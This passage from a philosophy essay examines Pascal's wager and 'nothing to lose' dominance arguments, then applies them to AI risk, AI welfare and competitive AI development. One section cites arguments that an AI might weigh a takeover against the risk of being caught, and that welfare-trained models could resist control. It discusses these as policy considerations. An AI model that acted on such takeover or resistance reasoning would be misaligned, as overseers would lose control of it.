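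This argument also fails if the perverse master is added, because a believer whom he punishes does worse than a contented unbeliever. The argument is therefore most secure for someone who is certain that there are no gods of any kind, even though that person escaped the first argument.

Duncan's *Religion and Secular Utility* examines in detail Jordan's way around the perverse master, a rule called "Next Best Thing" for people who have no probabilities. The rule is to choose an option if its best and worst outcomes are at least as good as those of its rivals and it does better in all the other cases. In the three-column table, believers and unbelievers each have a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, so the rule selects belief if believers are happier in the column with no god. Jordan calls this the Jamesian wager and restricts it to people who find the evidence for and against God roughly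 balanced. The rule is less safe than dominance. If Pascal's God had probability 0.1 and the perverse master 0.3, an earthly gain of 2 would still leave belief 1.8 worse than unbelief, so the rule is reliable only if the two gods are about equally probable or the perverse master is less probable.

### Are believers better off?

The closing argument is valid, but its soundness depends on the factual claim that believers are better off even in a world without God. Saka's table assumes this by giving believers 250 units of happiness in that world and unbelievers 200. Saka immediately asks what happens if the unbeliever is a happy hedonist or the believer a miserable puritan. If the puritan has only 150 units, the puritan is 50 units worse off than the unbeliever in a world without God, so believing no longer dominates. Saka then turns to expected utility, as Pascal did.

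Jordan relies on research into religion and wellbeing, chiefly a large 2001 review by Harold Koenig and colleagues. It found that 80% of the studies of religious belief and happiness reported at least one significant positive correlation. It also linked attending services at least weekly with 25–33% lower mortality over follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years. Duncan reports that Richard Sloan, in a book, criticised this research for ignoring confounding variables and, in some cases, changing hypotheses after the results were in. The Philosophers’ Magazine notes Saka's point that some studies find religion good for individuals but bad for societies.

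Even if the correlations are causal, they hold only on average. Pascal tells each reader that they will gain, but an average gain is compatible with many strict believers being miserable. Jackson adds in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism* that religions often predict hardship. The New Testament warns Christians of "many hardships", Judaism forbids idolatry even on pain of death, and some saints have lived in poverty or died as martyrs.

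Martyrdom also creates a problem for the form of the argument. "Gain in earthly life" occupies a single cell, but a religious life can go well or badly. If we divide the column into a state in which the believer prospers and one in which persecutors kill them, the worst outcome of wagering is far below the best outcome of not wagering. The cell can still represent a gain if it contains an average of the two, but calculating that average requires probabilities. The argument might then oblige a strict atheist whose own prospects are good, but it would no longer rely on utilities alone.

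Duncan raises a different doubt, that happiness may be worth less if it comes from a false belief. He cites Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends secretly ridicule him. Many people judge such lives to be worse than they feel from the inside. If so, we should discount the believer's religious happiness if God does not exist, which is the case where Jordan needs that happiness. Jordan claims only that believers are happier "at least slightly", so a small discount could be enough to remove their advantage. Suppose a believer has 205 units of happiness, 50 of them from religious belief, and an unbeliever has 200. Discounting those 50 units by more than 10% puts the unbeliever ahead.

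The discount is a bigger problem for Jordan than for Pascal. The comfort of expecting heaven depends on a belief that may be false, but Pascal's list consists mostly of virtues, such as generosity, that are just as real if God does not exist. Pascal's difficulty is whether people need to wager to acquire them. In a debate published by Internet Infidels, John Schellenberg replied to Jordan that a person who believes no religious proposition can still hope that one is true, or act as if it is, and so get whatever benefits a religious life offers. This leaves Pascal's advice largely intact, since wagering in his sense begins with acting as if one believed. Unbelievers who are virtuous without any religious practice are a more serious problem for him.

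### The Buddha's wager

The same problem arises for the Buddha's argument in the *Apaṇṇaka Sutta*, in which accepting karmic rebirth superduperdominates denying it. Finnigan reconstructs the outcomes as follows:

| Choice | Karmic rebirth | No karmic rebirth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Praise from the wise, good rebirth | Praise from the wise |
| Deny it | Censure from the wise, bad rebirth | Censure from the wise |

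Someone who gives rebirth probability 0 can ignore the first column and will still find acceptance better in the second. Finnigan therefore thinks that the Buddha's wager, like Pascal's closing argument, avoids the objection from probability 0.

She still denies that rationality requires anyone to accept rebirth, because she thinks the argument is valid but unsound. One of her reasons parallels the many-gods objection. Hindus, Jains and Sikhs also believe in karmic rebirth, so the argument does not establish a duty to accept the Buddhist version. This seems the weaker reason, since accepting rebirth in general could still be better than denying it. The dominance would fail only if the table included something like a perverse karma that rewards denial.

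Finnigan's deeper objection is that people who deny rebirth may behave well for reasons other than fear of its consequences, such as the wish for praise. They would then receive the same praise as believers and, if there is rebirth, the same good rebirth, so the two choices would have equally good outcomes either way. One could answer that believers are more likely to behave well because they have an extra reason to, but she points out that this answer relies on probabilities, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

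A defender might say instead that the wise would censure the denial itself, even if the denier behaved well. The sutta states that denying rebirth is a wrong view. But if the Buddha's householders knew that the denial was false, they would not need a wager, so Finnigan recommends dropping the premise that it is false.

In Pascal's case, a virtuous unbeliever restores the tie only in the column where God does not exist. If God exists, good conduct does not spare the unbeliever misery, because Pascal's God rewards those who wager. If he does not, and the unbeliever can be as generous, truthful and happy as any believer, wagering brings no gain. The strict atheist is then free to wager either way, and should wager against God if the unbeliever also enjoys the luxury that the believer gives up.

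## "Nothing to lose" arguments about AI priorities

Like Pascal's bet, a precaution can be appealing because you will be glad you acted if the danger is real and will have lost nothing if it isn't. Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the wager's influence on debates about genetic research and medicine but does not discuss AI. Hájek and Jackson mention AI briefly, as a case of reasoning about enormous losses. Applying the superdominance objection to AI therefore extends Hájek's work and is not an argument he makes himself.

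### Precedents in genetics and medicine

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument for a total ban on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. He attributed the argument to Mazzocchi. It held that the research might create a bacterium against which humans were helpless, the "Andromeda scenario", and that the research should be banned if this had "even the smallest possibility of occurring". Hájek reads the argument as giving the scenario negative infinite utility. On that reading the ban could be required even if it were very expensive, so the argument resembles Pascal's later argument, which relies on an infinite reward.

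The medical cases are closer to the first argument. Jim Stone argued in 2007 that a version of the wager applies to sustaining patients in a persistent vegetative state, and Jukka Varelius later disagreed. If such a patient has no awareness, further treatment presumably leaves the patient no worse off, which looks like Pascal's tie. But treatment still burdens the family and the hospital, so the tie depends on whose interests the decision table includes.

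David Shaw and David Conway (2010) brought the wager into a debate about using antibiotics to prevent an inflammation of the heart, in an article whose title refers to the "No-Lose" philosophy in medicine. A patient who would never have developed the inflammation can still lose something by taking antibiotics, because the drugs can cause allergic reactions and encourage resistance.

### The contrast with Pascal's mugging

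Arguments that a tiny chance of a vast loss outweighs everything else work differently. Philosophers discuss them as "Pascal's mugging", a term Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

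Many people think Pascal shouldn't hand over his wallet. Some philosophers would let him treat very small probabilities as 0, but Hájek and Jackson report objections to that too, including an argument that people who do so will accept series of bets that are certain to lose them money. The dispute arises because the wallet is worth something. If it were worthless and the mugger could do no harm, Pascal could hand it over without believing in enormous rewards. The superdominance objection concerns only "nothing to lose" arguments, which claim that doing what they recommend means giving up nothing of value.

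Derek Leben's argument about AI belongs with the mugging. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben concludes that creating AI is always the better choice, though Hájek and Jackson cite him as concluding that the risks outweigh the benefits. He begins with the case against creating AI, which is that there is a plausible chance it would destroy humanity, and that such a chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. He rejects this case because humanity might also die out for lack of superintelligent AI. He thinks the two infinite losses cancel, so the choice depends on the finite benefits, which favor creating AI.

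The cancellation is doubtful. Adding a finite benefit to an infinite loss leaves the loss infinite, so on the usual arithmetic the two options tie. If the loss is finite, the two risks cancel only when they are equally probable. Suppose extinction is a loss of a million units and is one percentage point more likely with AI than without it. Creating AI then adds an expected loss of 10,000 units, which its other benefits would have to exceed.

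Many people who worry about AI don't assume that precautions have no downside or that the possible loss is infinite. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He says that such probabilities are not "Pascal's wager territory" and that the losses need not be infinite to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that leading researchers were giving odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

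Even when disaster is likely, a request to help prevent it can be a Pascal's mugging if your action is very unlikely to make a difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't do it. The post argues that the chance of making a difference is high enough in the case of AI, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone with influence over the outcome. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests that this chance need not be very high, since people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks.

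### Preventing an AI catastrophe

A "nothing to lose" argument for giving priority to preventing an AI catastrophe would need a table like this one. The numbers are illustrative, and prevention is assumed to halve the expected harm.

| Choice | AI is dangerous without precautions | AI is safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise prevention | −5 | 0 |
| Do not prioritise it | −10 | 0 |

Prevention weakly dominates but does not superdominate, because its worst outcome (−5) is lower than the best outcome of doing nothing (0). Pascal's God reliably rewards those who wager for him, but a precaution against AI may fail, so people who took it in a dangerous world could easily end up worse off than people who ignored the problem in a safe one. Only a completely effective precaution, with 0 in both columns, would superdominate.

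Even then, someone who gave the danger probability 0 would face a tie and could rationally decline. This position is harder to defend than the strict atheist's, because an AI catastrophe involves no obvious contradiction and regularity would therefore forbid giving it probability 0. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow comes close to this position in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He does not believe that current techniques will lead to intelligence, and he likens Bengio's case for precautions to Pascal's wager. But he also promises to help fight a dangerous AI if it is still a threat after more pressing problems have been dealt with, which suggests that he does not rule it out.

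The second column is therefore the weaker point. Bengio does not claim that the options tie there. He accepts that slowing down could mean finding "the cure for cancer a bit later", and argues that the delay is worth it to avoid a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. If AI is safe, people who die waiting for the cure have lost a great deal.

Precautions also cost money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and estimates how much consumption the planner would give up to avoid the risk. Even at a probability of about 1%, which the paper associates with the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. This result supports spending far more on safety, but on the grounds that the benefit exceeds a large cost.

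The probability matters again if prevention makes the outcome in the second column worse. If it lowered the value of a safe world by just 0.1, prevention would be better in the table above only for people who put the probability of danger above 1/51, or about 2%. The median researcher in Bengio's survey would still favour it, but someone who put the probability at 1% would not.

Doctorow has a different complaint about cost. He asks how anyone could know they had lost the bet, since the world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion and AI enthusiasts always want more. But that money went into building AI, so it counts against betting that AI will succeed. A precaution that slowed construction might even reduce such spending.

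Bengio reports that people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophe because it draws attention away from harms that AI already does to human rights. He replies that nobody asks others to stop discussing climate change because it distracts from child labour, and that people concerned about either catastrophe or present harms want public oversight of AI. This is a good reason to think that the two causes can share laws and regulators. It is less convincing for research money and skilled staff, which can't be used for both at once, and arguments about priorities are largely about how to divide these resources.

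Other critics contrast the near-certain benefits of AI with its speculative dangers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this as a common argument against regulation and answers it with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that "a large margin of safety" makes sense when the probability of a potential catastrophe can't be calculated. This is a reason to accept some loss without knowing the odds, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to lose.

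Precautions might also fail to help in the first column. *AI Safety* (2024) assumes that AI is an existential threat and argues that safety work may make it worse. The paper compares AI developers to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Equipment that lets the climber get higher makes the fall deadlier, and safety measures may similarly let AI grow more powerful before it fails. The paper maintains that this argument holds even if its central assumptions are weakened. If it is right about even some measures, those measures do not dominate inaction in any sense, however cheap they are.

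### Care for AI systems

The same reasoning can support kindness to AI systems that might be conscious. Kindness would spare them suffering if they can suffer, and little seems to be lost if they can't. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. Business Standard reported at the time that the company was highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. These exemptions and the word "needless" limit what users have to give up, since those with a reason for what they are doing are mostly unaffected.

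| Choice | The models can suffer | The models cannot suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban cruelty | Less suffering | Status quo, minus any cost of the ban |
| Allow cruelty | More suffering | Status quo |

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, has made two replies. According to the same Business Standard report, he argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He is disputing the probability of the first column. Even if he were entitled to be certain, his argument would show only that a ban with no downside is optional.

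His later reply disputes that there is nothing to lose. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. If so, the second column is no longer a tie, since people could lose control of machines that never had any welfare to protect. Unlike his first reply, this one gives a reason against welfare measures. But it is most relevant to what developers teach their models, because a rule about how customers behave need not involve telling a model that its welfare matters.

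Others think that treating AI systems well could instead improve safety. *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* argues that an AI considering a takeover would weigh the risk of being caught against how bad its situation would be if it did nothing, so better treatment could make a takeover less attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend economic rights for AI systems on similar grounds, because trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Their case rests on human safety, not AI welfare. If they are right, some forms of good treatment have benefits even if the systems feel nothing, as long as the systems pursue their own goals. The disagreement with Suleyman is about how AI systems will behave, so settling whether they are conscious would not resolve it.

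Some arguments for AI welfare do not claim that it is cheap. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) measures the risk of suffering by multiplying the probability that a type of system is conscious, the number of such systems and how much they might suffer. With a billion systems and a probability of one in a thousand, the expected number of conscious systems is a million. A number that large could justify expensive measures, but the result is sensitive to the probability, and anyone who sets it at zero gets a risk of zero however many systems there are.

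### Building AI because others will

People also use a version of the "nothing to lose" argument to justify taking risks. Bengio describes some people who see no point in regulating AI because "the genie is out of the bottle", and others who fear that China will take the lead if the West slows down. A company might similarly reason that refusing to build advanced AI would achieve nothing because a rival would build it. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* argues against building artificial general intelligence, but grants that competition makes a pause look like "economic suicide".

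The following table generously assumes that the company is somewhat safer than its rivals and that it gains from building even when they hold back.

| Company | Rivals build | Rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −8 | 3 |
| Refrain | −10 | 2 |

Building strictly dominates refraining, so a sceptic can't object that the two options tie in some state. But building doesn't superdominate, because its worst outcome (−8) is far below the best outcome of refraining (2). The argument therefore needs act-state independence, which means that rivals must be equally likely to build whether or not the company does. Suppose they build with probability 0.9 if the company builds and 0.7 if it refrains. Refraining then has a higher expected utility (−6.4) than building (−6.9).

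It is hard to see how wagering could affect whether God exists, but easy to imagine how one country's choices about AI could affect another's. Bengio notes that fear of American AI spurs the Chinese government to go faster, just as fear of China spurs the West. He thinks a treaty is possible if both sides see a common interest in avoiding extinction and can check that the other is complying. Checking is difficult because software is easy to hide, but few companies make the advanced chips, which gives governments some leverage.

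A single company has less influence than a government. If it withdrew, its staff and customers might move to a competitor, and rivals might be almost as likely to build the technology as before. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a better excuse for one company than for a country that could negotiate. But it is a poor excuse when a company uses it to oppose those negotiations.

The first column, where rivals build, also needs defending. Bengio argues that if humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI, it will not matter whose political system built it. Building and refraining would then be equally bad in this column, unless the company is more likely than its rivals to keep its AI under control.

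### Measures worth taking either way

Some measures could help even if the danger isn't real. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better protection of hospitals and power grids, for instance, would also help against ordinary criminals and accidents. Another such measure is to create international "digital public goods", open and auditable technology that no corporation controls. Bengio wants them as a defence against future AI, while Doctorow wants them now as a defence against existing technology companies.

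Suppose such a measure has a net value of 2 if AI is safe, and reduces the harm from −10 to −5 if AI is dangerous.

| Choice | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Build resilience | −5 | 2 |
| Do not build it | −10 | 0 |

Resilience strictly dominates because it is better in both columns, so even someone certain that AI is safe has a reason to build resilience. For superduperdominance, the −5 would also have to rise above 0. Few defences could be good enough to make a resilient society facing dangerous AI better off than an unprepared society whose AI was harmless.

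The difference matters if resilience changes how developers behave, since they might take more risks if they expected society to cope with the results. If that raised the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.5, resilience would have an expected utility of −1.5, compared with −1 without it. Strict dominance does not rule out this reversal, as superduperdominance would.

The 2 in the second column also has to be compared with the payoffs from other uses of the money. Protecting a power grid may be worthwhile and still be a worse investment than a vaccine. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses an argument with a related problem. The argument holds that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, which we already have reason to reduce, and concludes that there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper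 notes that this conclusion is open to debate. Reducing human frailty could be better than doing nothing in every state, yet do far less good than work aimed directly at a takeover if the danger is real.
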